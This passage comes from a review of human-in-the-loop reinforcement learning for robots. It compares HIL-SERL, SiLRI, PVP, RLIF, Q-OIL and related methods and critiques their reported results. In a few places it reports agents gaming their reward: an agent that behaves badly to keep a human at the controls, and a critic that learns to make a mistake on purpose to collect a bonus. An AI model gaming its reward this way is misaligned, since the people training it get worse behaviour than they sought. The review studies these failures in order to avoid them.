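| Average share of positive responses | 78% | 93% |
| Change in the odds of a thumbs up for each extra unit of perceived safety | × 2.9 | × 1.07 |

Requests produced more feedback without a clear increase in mental workload or the time spent on each response. But volunteered feedback was a much better guide to how safe people felt, as measured by a later questionnaire. The last row comes from the study's statistical model. The difference between the groups is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, since the ratio between the two multipliers could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.1 to 6.7.

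Coroiu and colleagues suggest two ways that their setup of the requests may explain part of this difference. Each request arrived just after the robot had finished a job, which may have encouraged approval. The robots also stopped within a metre of anyone else, so people could truthfully say the distance was "sufficient" even if it made them uncomfortable.

They also conclude that volunteered feedback was more sensitive to physical danger, but their figures don't support this. In their model, participants who were asked for feedback were less likely to give a thumbs up when the risk of a collision with them was higher. Among those who volunteered feedback, the risk made almost no difference, and the gap between the groups could be due to chance.

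The analysis also leaves out four people who gave no feedback, and a system that waits for people to volunteer feedback would learn nothing from them. The 44 participants were employees of the research institute. No robot learned from their answers, so the study measures the quality of feedback, not the speed of learning.

### Learning a reward from ratings

People can also rate recordings after the agent has finished, which avoids the problem of delay. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) had eight people rate short clips of two simulated robots, an arm reaching for a target (Reacher) and a one-legged robot hopping forward (Hopper). They could replay or skip clips and choose their own rating scale, and they used between 4 and 12 levels.

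GUIDE's imitated trainer tries to reproduce the exact score, but this method, called R4, uses only the order of the ratings. It takes one clip from each of the n rating levels, adds up the predicted rewards in each clip and ranks the totals. It then adjusts the reward network to reduce the error

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(\hat R_i - c_i)^2$$

where c is the person's rating, counted from 0 upwards, and R̂ is the predicted rank. Suppose a person rates three clips 0, 1 and 2, and the network predicts totals of 3, 1 and 5. The predicted ranks are 1, 0 and 2, so the error is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or 0.67. The network has the first two clips in the wrong order, and training pushes their totals towards the right one. (R4 uses smoothed ranks, because whole-number ranks don't change gradually enough to train on.)

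An earlier rating method pushed all clips with the same rating towards the same total. R4 allows two clips rated "good" to have different totals. Even with noisy ratings, R4 should find the right order as long as better clips get higher ratings on average.

Kharyal and colleagues used 100 ratings from each person to train reward networks, then trained new agents on those rewards alone. They judged the agents by the task reward, which the agents never saw. In Hopper, agents trained with R4 reached an average of 1,410 points, compared with 724 for the earlier method, and the area under their learning curve was about twice as large. In Reacher, where scores are negative, they finished at −27.7, compared with −44.6 for the earlier method. Participants found rating easy, with an average workload of 2.05 out of 7, although the first three didn't fill in the questionnaire.

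Seven of the eight participants had a background in computing or AI, which weakens the study as evidence about non-experts. The study also doesn't show that ratings save training time compared with learning from the task reward, because the clips came from agents that had already trained on that reward, for 1,000 episodes in Reacher and 1,500 in Hopper.

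## Taking over from a robot: HIL-SERL and SiLRI

An agent that receives scores or ratings still has to find better actions by itself. On a real robot arm, this search is slow, and a bad move can jam or break a part. Luo, Xu and colleagues built HIL-SERL so that a person could take the controls whenever the robot got into trouble (*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, 2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025). Using camera images, the robots learned tasks such as plugging a memory card into a motherboard and fitting a car dashboard with two arms, most of them within two and a half hours.

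### How HIL-SERL learns

Training a robot on a new task goes as follows:

1. The operator steers the robot by hand to collect about 200 pictures of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. A network learns to tell them apart, and from then on it supplies the task reward, 1 for success and 0 for anything else.
2. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. These demonstrations go into a replay buffer of their own.
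3. The robot practises, choosing ten actions a second. The operator watches with a hand on a SpaceMouse, a knob that moves the arm in whatever direction the operator pushes or twists it, and can take over at any step.
4. The robot's own steps go into a second buffer. The operator's steps go into both.
5. Meanwhile, the critic and the policy train on batches of stored steps, half from each buffer.

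The equal split gives human actions extra weight. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps and the robot's buffer holds 20,000, training uses each demonstrated step ten times as often as each of the robot's own. This matters most early on, when the robot rarely succeeds by itself.

The critic learns much as in Q-learning, by reducing the error

$$[\,Q(s,a) - (r + \gamma\,Q(s',a'))\,]^2$$

where a may be the robot's action or the operator's, and a′ is the action that the current policy would take next. Nothing in this formula rewards the robot for acting like the operator. A human action gets a high value only if it leads to success, and a higher one if success comes sooner.

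The discount therefore pushes the robot to work faster than its teacher. In the memory card task, the discount was 0.97 per step. The trained robot took 4.8 seconds on average, while a robot that imitated the operator took 8.3. At the start of an attempt, a success 4.8 seconds away is worth nearly three times as much as one 8.3 seconds away.

The operator should intervene often at first and less as the robot improves. Luo and colleagues warn against long takeovers that repeatedly steer the robot all the way to success, because the critic then overestimates the value of the robot's situation and training can become unstable.

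### Results on assembly tasks

Luo and colleagues mainly compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, a 2019 method that trains a policy by behaviour cloning on demonstrations and corrections. Both methods used the same number of episodes and roughly the same number of takeovers. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 test attempts at every task in the table, while HG-DAgger's success rate averaged 49.7 per cent.

| Task | HIL-SERL training (hours) | Success by imitation | Seconds per attempt, imitation | Seconds per attempt, HIL-SERL |
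|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Solid-state drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Cable clip | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| IKEA shelf, two side panels | 2 and 1.75 | 77% and 79% | 6.5 and 5.0 | 2.7 and 2.4 |
| IKEA shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Car dashboard | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Passing an object between arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
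| Timing belt | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whipping a block from a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | – | – |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

The last two rows provide little evidence about takeovers. A person can't usefully take over in the middle of a whip stroke, so for Jenga HIL-SERL learned from 30 demonstrations and its own practice. The imitating robots in those two rows learned only from demonstrations.

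To test the takeovers' contribution, Luo and colleagues removed them on three tasks and raised the number of demonstrations to 200. Success fell to 48 per cent on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100 per cent on the pan task. With neither takeovers nor demonstrations, the robot never succeeded at any of the three. We can't calculate a speed-up from these results, because the unaided robot never reached the success threshold.

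### Five readings of one takeover

A takeover contains several pieces of information, and methods differ in which ones they use. Suppose a robot arm takes ten steps to insert a memory card. Steps 1 to 3 go well, but in steps 4 and 5 the arm drifts left of the slot. At step 6, the policy is about to move further left when the operator takes over, moves the card right for three steps and hands back control. The robot pushes the card in at step 10.

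HG-DAgger keeps the operator's three moves as examples to copy and throws away the robot's own steps. If the operator took a clumsy path back to the slot, the robot learns to take it too.

Sirius, another imitation method, also uses the timing of the takeover. According to *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), Sirius treats a fixed number of steps before each takeover as bad and gives them zero weight in training. With a window of two steps, it would ignore the drift.

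HIL-SERL learns from the whole attempt, so it credits the robot's drift for a success that depended on the operator's rescue. That credit will shrink if the robot drifts the same way in other attempts and nobody rescues it.

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. It therefore drops the task reward and learns from the person's decision to step in. The last step before a takeover gets a reward of −1 and every other step gets 0, so the robot learns to avoid being interrupted.

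PVP, short for Proxy Value Propagation, treats the takeover as a preference between two actions. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, record what the operator did, a_h, and what the agent would have done in the same state, a_n. The critic then reduces

$$[\,Q(s,a_h) - 1\,]^2 + [\,Q(s,a_n) + 1\,]^2$$

which pushes the operator's action towards a value of +1 and the rejected action towards −1. The usual update, without any reward, spreads these values to other states.

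With a discount of 0.9, the values in the example work out as follows.

| Method | Drift in steps 4 and 5 | Operator's moves in steps 6 to 8 | Rejected move at step 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Discarded | Copied | Not used |
| Sirius | Zero weight | Copied | Not used |
| HIL-SERL | Worth 0.53 and 0.59 | Worth 0.66 to 0.81 | Not used |
| RLIF | Worth −0.9 and −1 | Worth 0 | Not used |
| PVP | Worth 0.81 and 0.9 | Worth 1 | Worth −1 |

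PVP also credits the drift, because the drift leads to a state where the operator's action has a value of 1. Rewarding the agent for human control works even worse. When Peng and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for every step under human control, the agent learned nothing useful, because it earned the most by behaving badly enough to keep the person at the controls, so they use values instead. Praise caused similar loops in earlier experiments. People used PVP to train agents to drive in simulators and in Grand Theft Auto V, and these agents learned much faster than agents trained with the same algorithm on a task reward.

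RLIF seems the best suited to non-experts. Luo and colleagues tested it with simulated teachers of very different ability. In Hopper, the one-legged robot, one teacher scored only about 15 by itself, on a scale where an expert scores 100. With this teacher, RLIF reached 108, compared with 25 for HG-DAgger.

However, these teachers were much better at judging the robot than at controlling it. They compared actions using a separate value function, and when the robot's action was clearly worse than its own, a typical teacher stepped in 95 per cent of the time. When a poor teacher stepped in at random moments, the Hopper score fell to 75. On a task where a robot hand turns a pen, success fell from 64 to 28 per cent, no better than HG-DAgger. RLIF can therefore work without skilled corrections, but it needs a person who notices mistakes promptly.

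It also needs the operator to step in when the robot makes no progress, as well as when there is danger, because a robot that stands still and never triggers a takeover gets the highest possible return. With an expert user intervening this way, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, succeeding 100 per cent of the time. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95 per cent of the time.

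### SiLRI: copying people where they agree

HIL-SERL can end up performing better than a clumsy operator, but it learns slowly from a good one because its critic has to learn which human actions are worth repeating. With imitation, the policy learns from those actions immediately but then keeps their faults. SiLRI combines reinforcement learning and imitation in proportions that depend on the state. Zhao, Jin and colleagues, who introduced SiLRI in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025), got the idea from 20 demonstrations of hanging a Chinese knot, a decorative cord, on a hook. The operators' movements were similar each time they picked up the knot but varied widely in the parts that needed precision.

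The policy should stay close to the human action where people are consistent and may depart from it where they aren't:

$$\|\pi(s) - \beta(s)\| \le k\,\sigma(s)$$

Here π(s) is the robot's action in state s, β(s) is the average human action in that state, and σ(s) is the standard deviation of human actions there. A network estimates β and σ from the demonstrations and takeovers.

To enforce the limit, SiLRI gives every state a multiplier λ(s), which is never negative, and trains the policy to reduce

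$$\frac{1}{\lambda(s)+1}\Big[-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda(s)\,\|\pi(s)-\beta(s)\|^2\Big]$$

The first term favours actions that the critic rates highly, and the second favours copying. The two have equal weight when λ is 1. When λ is zero the robot follows only the critic, and when λ is very large it only copies. Another network learns λ, raising it in states where the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it where the policy is within the limit. In the tasks for which Zhao and colleagues plot λ, its average quickly rose above 1 and later settled at around 0.3, which puts about 23 per cent of the weight on copying.

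The limit they used in training is looser than the formula suggests. The squared distance between the robot's action and the human average can be up to 6σ(s) + 0.1, where σ(s) is the spread of the human actions and 6 is the number of ways the arm can move or turn. Suppose the spread is 0.02 where people pick up the knot and 0.3 near the hook. The limits are then 0.22 and 1.9, which allow distances of 0.47 and 1.38. Each of the six components of an action runs from −1 to 1. Even if people agreed perfectly, the robot's action could still differ from theirs by 0.32.

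SiLRI treats consistency as a sign of quality, but an operator can keep making the same mistake. Their actions then have a small spread, so SiLRI will pull the robot towards the mistake, much as Advise overcounts a label that one trainer repeats. SiLRI can also mistake good actions for poor ones. If people pass an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right the other half, the spread is large even though both routes are good, and the average action points straight at the obstacle.

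### SiLRI's speed-up

Zhao and colleagues trained two kinds of robot arm on eight tasks, for 40 to 65 minutes each. They report that SiLRI cut the time to 90 per cent success by at least 50 per cent, or 18 minutes, compared with HIL-SERL. In opening a cabinet, for example, SiLRI reached about 90 per cent after 15 minutes, and HIL-SERL reached a similar level about 20 minutes later.

The figure can only apply to tasks where both methods reach 90 per cent. After training, Zhao and colleagues tested four of the tasks with 15 attempts each, and HIL-SERL exceeded 90 per cent in one of them. The figures in brackets come from attempts where the researchers moved the object while the robot was working.

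| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93% (7%) | 93% (33%) | 100% (93%) |
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | 53% (27%) | 27% (20%) | 67% (47%) |
| Hanging the knot | 53% (27%) | 0% (0%) | 100% (53%) |
| Picking up a spoon | 87% (27%) | 47% (27%) | 87% (80%) |

HIL-SERL had a perfect record in the original study, and Zhao and colleagues attribute its failures here to a harder setting. Objects could be up to 30 centimetres from where they started along each axis, compared with less than 10 in earlier work, and the arm could rotate freely. A robot that depends on its own exploration therefore has far more to explore.

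HG-DAgger did noticeably better than the other methods for the first ten minutes, so a measure of early advantage would have ranked it first. It then fell behind as bad corrections accumulated. On the knot task, its success rate dropped to 40 per cent during training, while SiLRI reached a steady 100 per cent after an hour.

Zhao and colleagues tested SiLRI on the bin task with parts removed. The version without copying took about 13 minutes longer to reach the same level as the full method. Without the critic's guidance, performance fell sharply. A fixed weight of 0.5 on copying gave an equally fast start, but success declined later as the operator added poor corrections. This supports using an adjustable weight, though only on one task.

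The operators also followed a written procedure for when to intervene. They completed the first three to five episodes themselves. After that, if the robot went badly off course, they were to leave it alone until time ran out, unless it had already made the same serious error twice in the same place. After five failures in a row, they were to give a full demonstration. Zhao and colleagues admit that nobody can follow these rules strictly, but they found that the timing of interventions mattered a great deal, especially for HIL-SERL.

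### What the 2026 methods change

Several later systems keep most of HIL-SERL and alter how it uses a takeover. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, combine PVP's preference with a task reward. They pull the policy towards the operator's action and push it away from the rejected one, with a strength that depends on the state. For states where the operator took over, the target for this strength is

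$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-[Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,a_\pi)]}}$$

where a_π is what the policy would do in that state now. If the critic rates the operator's action 2 points higher, the strength is 0.88. If the robot has since found something 2 points better than the operator's action, it drops to 0.12.

Mo and colleagues also tested how much SiLRI depends on good corrections. In a task where the robot had to move a sandbag, OHP-RL succeeded 68 per cent of the time and SiLRI 66 per cent when the operator steered the robot back towards the right path. When the operator only steered it away from danger, which is reasonable for a nervous beginner but a poor action to copy, success fell to 52 per cent for OHP-RL and 30 per cent for SiLRI.

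PACT, the method in Liu, Liu and colleagues' *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), addresses the undeserved credit in HIL-SERL's critic. A network learns from the demonstrations to estimate task progress, and flags stretches before a takeover where progress went backwards. PACT then lowers the critic's targets for those steps. In the memory card example, suppose the critic rates the rejected move left at 0.70 and the operator's move right at 0.66. The operator's choice shows that this order is wrong, so PACT subtracts the difference of 0.04 from the target for the last step of the drift, and 5 per cent of that difference from the target for the first step. If the critic already ranks the two moves correctly, PACT subtracts nothing, even if the drift is still overvalued.

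Across five tasks, PACT averaged 82.5 per cent success, compared with 58.0 per cent for HIL-SERL, and cut the share of steps under human control from 47.1 to 32.3 per cent. Training took 63.0 minutes on average instead of 80.7, which Liu and colleagues describe as 1.3 times faster. That ratio understates PACT's advantage, because PACT also finished training with a higher success rate. On the hardest task, PACT reached 62.5 per cent in 122 minutes, while HIL-SERL reached 10 per cent in 143.

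PACT's critic is no more accurate than HIL-SERL's by Liu and colleagues' measure, which compares the critic's estimates with the reward that actually followed. HIL-SERL overestimated the flagged steps in all five tasks, while PACT underestimated them in all five, and its error was larger in four. PACT's underestimates may not be a fault, since the operator was partly responsible for the reward that followed. *ReF-HIL* also changes the critic, by shaping its values around the operator's actions.

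Res-HIL first trains an imitation policy on 20 demonstrations and freezes it, then learns a correction to add to each of that policy's actions. If the frozen policy moves 0.3 to the right and the operator moves 0.1 to the left, the correction to copy is 0.4 to the left. Res-HIL also borrows RLIF's idea of penalizing takeovers. Working backwards from a takeover, it subtracts 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018 from the rewards of the three preceding steps. These penalties are small compared with the reward of 10 for success, and they apply only to the first two takeovers in an episode.

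After ten minutes of practice at threading a cable around a post and plugging it in, Res-HIL succeeded 92 per cent of the time with three cameras, while HIL-SERL never succeeded. But the frozen policy succeeded 70 per cent of the time before practice began. On an easier task, putting a peg in a hole, Iavorskaia and colleagues found that the penalties and the copying were both important. The full method reached 100 per cent success in 8 minutes. After half an hour, it had reached 92 per cent without the penalties and only 20 per cent without the copying.

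*UniIntervene++* goes furthest in reducing the operator's work, because a learned scheduler decides when the robot needs help. At each decision point, the scheduler estimates the value of leaving the policy in charge, steering the arm back to a demonstrated path, or running a program written around the steps of the task, and picks the option with the highest value. A small penalty for using help favours returning control to the policy. The scheduler also lets the policy run without help for set periods to measure how much it has improved. In a ring-moving task, the policy's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent as its success rate rose from zero to 88 per cent.

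A person controlled the robot for only 0.77 per cent of training steps, compared with 54.03 per cent for HIL-SERL. The robot still had help from some source for 56.04 per cent of steps, about as much as with HIL-SERL. When the researchers removed the task program, success fell to zero in both tasks where they tried this. The system therefore saves an operator's time by relying on a program that someone more experienced than a novice has to write for each task.

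The table compares final success rates, averaged over each study's own tasks. The row for SiLRI uses the four tasks tested above, without disturbances.

| Method | Main change from HIL-SERL | Average success | HIL-SERL on the same tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SiLRI | Copies people where they are consistent | 89% | 42% |
| OHP-RL | Adds a preference for the operator's action over the rejected one | 79% | 50% |
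| PACT | Lowers the value of bad steps before a takeover | 83% | 58% |
| Res-HIL | Learns corrections to a frozen imitation policy | 97% | 56% |
| UniIntervene++ | Lets a learned scheduler decide when to help | 90% | 84% |

The left-hand figures can't be used to rank the new methods, because the tasks, robots and operators all differ. HIL-SERL's average ranges from 42 to 84 per cent, and was 100 per cent in the study that introduced the method.

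### Who held the controls

None of these robot studies tested a group of novices. Luo and colleagues don't describe HIL-SERL's operators, but they credit three of the four researchers with carrying out experiments, so the operators were probably people who had built the system. An expert user trained RLIF's real robot. The papers on OHP-RL, PACT and Res-HIL don't say how many operators there were or how much practice they had. According to *UniIntervene++*, a weakness of current systems is that they need a skilled operator to watch constantly.

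Zhao and colleagues come closest to an answer. For each task, the same person operated every method, which kept skill constant but let that person's habits affect the whole comparison. They then compared a skilled and an unskilled operator on the T-shaped block. The skilled operator needed 99 steps on average to complete the task and the unskilled one needed 125. Averaged over the two, SiLRI's success rate was about 74 per cent towards the end of an hour's training. HG-DAgger's was 63 per cent, with a lower confidence limit of 40, so it seems to depend more on who operates it.

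That result is encouraging for SiLRI, but it comes from one unskilled person on one task. The comparison didn't include HIL-SERL, so the claim that SiLRI halves the training time hasn't been tested with a novice. The unskilled operator was also only moderately worse than the skilled one, at least by the number of steps.

Steering the robot may be easier for a beginner to learn than knowing when to take over. Zhao and colleagues note that an unskilled person can usually hang the knot after a few minutes of practice, while the robot needs at least an hour. Their remote-control device probably helps, because its joints stay aligned with the robot's and the operator can take over without a jolt. On timing, HIL-SERL's operators had to avoid finishing the task for the robot, and SiLRI's had to let an attempt that was bound to fail continue until time ran out. People without such instructions may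 well do neither, and the Q-OIL study examines their habits.

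## How people intervene in practice: the Q-OIL study

How well a robot learns from takeovers depends on when people step in and what they do next. Experiments with people are slow, so researchers often develop their methods with a simulated teacher that follows a fixed rule. RLIF's simulated teacher, for example, usually takes over when the robot's next action is clearly worse than the one the teacher would choose. Luo and colleagues warned that real people may behave differently. To find out, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, recorded people at the controls and used the recordings to build a more realistic simulated teacher and a new learning method.

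### Eight people and a simulated robot

Eight people each supervised a simulated robot arm on three pick-and-place and assembly tasks. The arm learned by HIL-SERL's method while they watched it from two camera views and took over with a SpaceMouse. They could move the robot's hand and open or close it, but not rotate it, a restriction meant to make steering easier. The 24 training runs produced about 2,000 attempts and 200,000 steps, and a person was in control for about 40,000 of those steps.

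According to the paper's appendix, all eight participants were already familiar with operating robots remotely, so they had some skill that novices lack. Novices would probably give worse corrections and might time them differently. The paper doesn't say whether the participants also had training in machine learning.

To judge the takeovers, Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate reference policy to master each task, along with a critic that estimated V\*(s), the value of a situation, and Q\*(s,a), the value of an action in it. The only reward was for success, so at a discount of 0.99, a situation n steps from success is worth about 0.99 to the power n. That is 0.90 at ten steps and 0.67 at forty.

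### When people step in

Recent progress predicted takeovers better than the quality of the robot's next action did. Teegavarapu and colleagues measured progress as the change in value over the last k steps, V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_{t−k}), and found that it was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and every task. If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's next action should also look worse just before a takeover. However, the ratio between its value and that of the reference policy's action in the same situation was nearly the same whether or not the person took over.

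Suppose two robots are both 30 steps from success and about to make the same move. One was 40 steps away a moment ago, while the other has been 30 steps away for some time. A rule based only on the next action treats them alike, but a person is more likely to take over from the second.

The participants' instructions may have encouraged this. The researchers first taught participants an intervention protocol, and describe them as stepping in when the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the protocol told them to do that, the result partly shows that people followed instructions.

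Other evidence on whether people track progress is mixed. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) used data from 120 people from a university community who supervised a real robot arm as it put shapes into coloured holes. Seven features of the robot's motion predicted the timing of corrections better than a single measure of efficiency did, and the paper concluded that people respond to the robot's history as well as its current state. But both models received the whole history, so the comparison shows only that several features matter. Leaving out the distance to the goal also improved predictions in most tests, which weakens the case that people track progress.

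Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, tested the role of history more directly, using 876 corrections from the same data. The model with the best forecasts assumed that the person sees the robot's behaviour get steadily worse until the takeover. Its average error was about 0.94 seconds, compared with 1.11 for a model in which the behaviour first improves and then gets worse. Shuffling the estimated values made the forecasts worse for five of the six models, so the order of the values carries information.

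Of the 3,585 corrections in the full set, people made only those 876 in the first 90 per cent of the robot's planned movement. The rest, about three-quarters, came in the last tenth, when the mistake was almost complete.

People's standards also depend on how good they think the robot is. In an earlier study of 60 people, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), some participants supervised a robot that would succeed by itself 75 per cent of the time, and others supervised one that would succeed 25 per cent of the time. People failed to correct 11.3 per cent of the weaker robot's attempts that were going to fail, compared with 2.8 per cent of the better robot's. They interrupted 9.8 per cent of the better robot's attempts that would have succeeded, compared with 2.0 per cent of the weaker robot's. A robot in training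 starts out weak and becomes competent, so the same person may get stricter during a session.

Teegavarapu and colleagues compare takeovers with parents helping their children. In *When Bayesians take over*, Shachnai, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues studied 60 parents whose four- and five-year-olds were putting on hockey gear. The parents took over more on the harder steps and when they thought their child was less skilled. The comparison is imperfect, since people supervising the weaker robot were more patient with it.

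### The quality of the corrections

Teegavarapu and colleagues scored each action by dividing the number of steps to success after that action by the number after the best one, so the best possible score is 1. People's demonstrations averaged 1.91 and their corrections averaged 3.16. A score of 3.16 means that success would take about 32 steps after the correction if it would take 10 after the best action.

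They also scored whole takeovers by the average progress per step:

$$\frac{1}{k}\log_\gamma\frac{V^*(s_t)}{V^*(s_{t+k})}$$

Here k is the length of the takeover. The logarithm converts values back into steps, so a score of 1 means each step brought the robot one step closer to success. If a person steers for eight steps and the robot goes from 30 steps away to 26, the score is 0.5. Of all takeovers, 83.0 per cent scored below 1. Some 30.1 per cent scored below zero, meaning the robot was further from success at the end of the takeover than at the start.

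The corrections still contained useful information. The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of cases, depending on the participant. *ROVE* (2026), which deals with humanoid robots, also treats takeovers as a mixture of good and bad data. Such robots are especially hard to control remotely.

These scores may be too harsh because the critic learned from the reference policy's behavior. If that policy always grasps an object from the right, a person who starts moving towards the left appears to be taking a detour, even if grasping from the left would work equally well.

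The third finding is that, in the situations where people had taken over, the robot's final policy chose actions with values at least as high as the people's. Since people and the final policy both succeeded about 70 to 80 per cent of the time, Teegavarapu and colleagues think the robot had often settled on a different solution. That is plausible, but the same gap in value would appear if people had carried out the same solution more clumsily. Comparing the paths that the people and the robot took would be a better test.

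### A model of when people take over

The researchers turned their first finding into a simulated teacher, which they call the progress-aware model. With G for the robot's progress over the last k steps, measured as before, the probability that this teacher takes over at a given step is

$$P(\text{takeover}) = \begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if } G < \delta\\ \beta & \text{if } G \ge \delta\end{cases}$$

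They tried windows k of 1 to 32 steps and thresholds δ between −0.5 and 0.5, and kept the pair that best predicted real takeovers. They used the same settings for every person and task: a window of 9 steps, a threshold of −0.158, and probabilities α = 0.599 and β = 0.377.

Because the threshold is negative, a robot standing still, with zero progress, gets the lower probability. It gets the higher one only if it loses a lot of ground, for example by dropping an object and going from 22 steps away to 44. The fitted model therefore describes setbacks better than stalls. The threshold is also fixed, so the model can't represent people who become stricter as the robot improves.

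The table compares its predictions with those of two other models on held-out human data.

| Model | Predicted takeovers that were real | Real takeovers that it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Recent progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Value of the next action, as in RLIF | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at people's average rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

The progress model is the best of the three, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted didn't happen. According to the appendix, the researchers also tuned the model on held-out data. If they used the same data to compare the models, the comparison overstates how well this one predicts takeovers.

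Once the simulated teacher takes over, it acts like a partly trained robot that succeeds 50 to 70 per cent of the time. It keeps control for a length of time sampled from the real takeovers, excluding the longest quarter.

### A perfect correlation with six methods

A simulated teacher is useful if it favours the same learning methods that real people do. To check this, four people trained robots with six methods on two of the tasks. Teegavarapu and colleagues ranked the methods by final success rate, did the same for each of the three simulated teachers, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation:

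$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. The progress model ranked all six methods in the same order as the real people did, so every d was zero and ρ was 1. The other two teachers matched people's ranking less closely. For example, the one based on the next action was too favourable to HG-DAgger.

The perfect match is unlikely to be luck alone, since a random order of the six methods would be right only once in 720 tries, or 0.14 per cent of the time. However, swapping two neighbouring methods would have lowered ρ to 0.94, so a perfect score can depend on one close result. Each method's place in the human ranking is based on only eight training runs. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn with real people, so their order may mean little. Three of the other methods, Q-OIL, Q-OIL without copying, and BC+RL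 (Q-OIL without its bonus), are versions of the same one. The correlation also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between methods, so a simulation could get the order right and still greatly exaggerate one method's lead.

The researchers tuned the model to predict takeovers, not to reproduce this ranking, so the tuning didn't guarantee a match. But they tuned it on human data from the same simulator, including the same two tasks. The result supports using the model to compare similar methods on similar tasks. A harder test would be to predict the ranking of new methods on new tasks with new people, preferably novices.

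### Two critics

If corrections are often poor but point in a useful direction, the robot should try them without having to keep following them. Q-OIL (Q-Optimistic Intervention Learning) adds a small bonus b to the reward for every step under human control. The robot then tends to try similar actions itself and learns from the task reward whether they work.

Q-OIL trains two critics. The task critic learns from the task reward alone, and the optimistic critic also includes the bonus. Training moves their estimates towards these targets:

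$$Q_{\text{task}}(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

$$Q_{\text{opt}}(s,a)\;\leftarrow\; r+\text{bonus}+\gamma\,Q_{\text{task}}(s',a')$$

Both use the task critic to estimate the value of the next state. The policy chooses actions that the optimistic critic rates highly, and also copies the corrections with a small weight of 0.1.

A three-state example shows why one critic isn't enough. A robot has to push a plug into a socket. From the start, it can align the plug with the socket or jam it against the edge. If the plug jams, the operator takes over and aligns it. Once the plug is aligned, one push completes the task for a reward of 1. Suppose the discount is 0.9 and the bonus is 0.2. Suppose also that the robot has learned to align a jammed plug as the operator did, but every stored example of that move still includes the bonus.

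| State and action | Task critic | Single critic with bonus | Optimistic critic in Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line: push | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jammed: operator's move | 0.90 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Start: move into line | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Start: jam the plug | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.81 |

A single critic assigns the operator's move a value of 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.10. The mistake that led to that move then gets a value of 0.9 × 1.10 = 0.99. Moving the plug into line has a value of only 0.90, so the robot learns to jam the plug on purpose.

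Q-OIL's optimistic critic also values the operator's move at 1.10. But it values the mistake using the task critic's value for the jammed state, which gives 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.81. The robot therefore learns to avoid jamming the plug, and to copy the rescue when the plug is jammed.

In this example, a single critic assigns the mistake a higher value whenever the bonus is larger than 1 − γ. At the discount of 0.99 that Teegavarapu and colleagues used in simulation, that limit is 0.01, so even their small bonus of 0.025 exceeded it. When they tried bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5 in the robot simulations, the success rate stayed about the same with two critics but fell with one critic as the bonus grew. Peng and colleagues had earlier seen a more extreme form of the problem. When they rewarded every step under human control, their agent learned nothing useful.

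Because the bonus never accumulates, it also limits the harm from a bad correction. Near the end of a task, a wasted step lowers the value by about 0.01, so a bonus of 0.025 can offset two or three wasted steps. If a correction wastes more than that, the optimistic critic should still assign a higher value to the robot's own action.

The bonus fades only partly as the robot improves. Teegavarapu and colleagues argue that it fades automatically, because people take over less and their corrections become a smaller share of the stored steps. But the old corrections stay in the replay buffer, and if the robot never repeats one by itself, every stored example of it still carries the bonus. The weight on copying doesn't fade either.

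### Results in simulation

With the progress model as the teacher, Q-OIL learned the three simulated tasks in fewer steps and reached higher success rates than HIL-SERL, HG-DAgger, Sirius, PVP, RLIF and BC+RL. Each run lasted 100,000 steps. The test suited Q-OIL because the researchers designed both the method and the simulated teacher around the same findings.

Another test varied the quality of the corrections. With a simulated teacher that always succeeded, most methods learned well, and imitation was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest teacher, which succeeded in 42 to 58 per cent of attempts, depending on the task. This comparison is the most relevant to non-experts, although the teacher was a partly trained robot and may not make the same mistakes as a human beginner.

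In the experiment with real people, four participants each trained all six methods on both tasks, for a total of 48 runs. The paper doesn't describe their experience. Q-OIL had the highest success rate and needed the fewest takeovers. HG-DAgger learned to some extent. HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn the tasks, and HIL-SERL also needed much more help. Copying the corrections made Q-OIL faster and more consistent on the longer task.

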